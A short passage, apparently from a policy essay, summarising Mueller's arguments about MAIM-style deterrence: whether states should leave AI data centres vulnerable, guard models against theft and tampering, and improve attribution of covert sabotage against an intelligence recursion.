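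Deliberately keeping an AI project vulnerable would be hard in any case. The American AI industry is large, has a lot of duplicate capacity, and belongs to several private companies, which would have to agree to leave their most valuable property exposed. Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival could do enough damage to deter the vulnerable state from misbehaving. A rival can do that much damage with a few nuclear warheads, but perhaps not by destroying one data centre.

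He also argues that protecting an AI industry alarms rivals less than most military preparations do, since a spare data centre can't attack anyone. This is convincing for ordinary commercial AI. But if the data centre is running an intelligence recursion, the rival fears the project itself, and protecting it takes away the rival's chance to stop it.

A state could compromise by guarding its models closely against theft and secret tampering while keeping its largest data centres above ground, within reach of missiles. A rival could still stop a recursion, but only with an open attack that would invite retaliation. The drawback is that the rival would lose milder options, such as secret tampering.

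Mueller considers better attribution desirable whichever course a state chooses. It discourages secret attacks without adding to anyone's offensive power, and a rival can still act openly against a project it can't tolerate. But better attribution would also make covert sabotage riskier, and covert sabotage is the step on MAIM's escalation ladder least likely to start a war.
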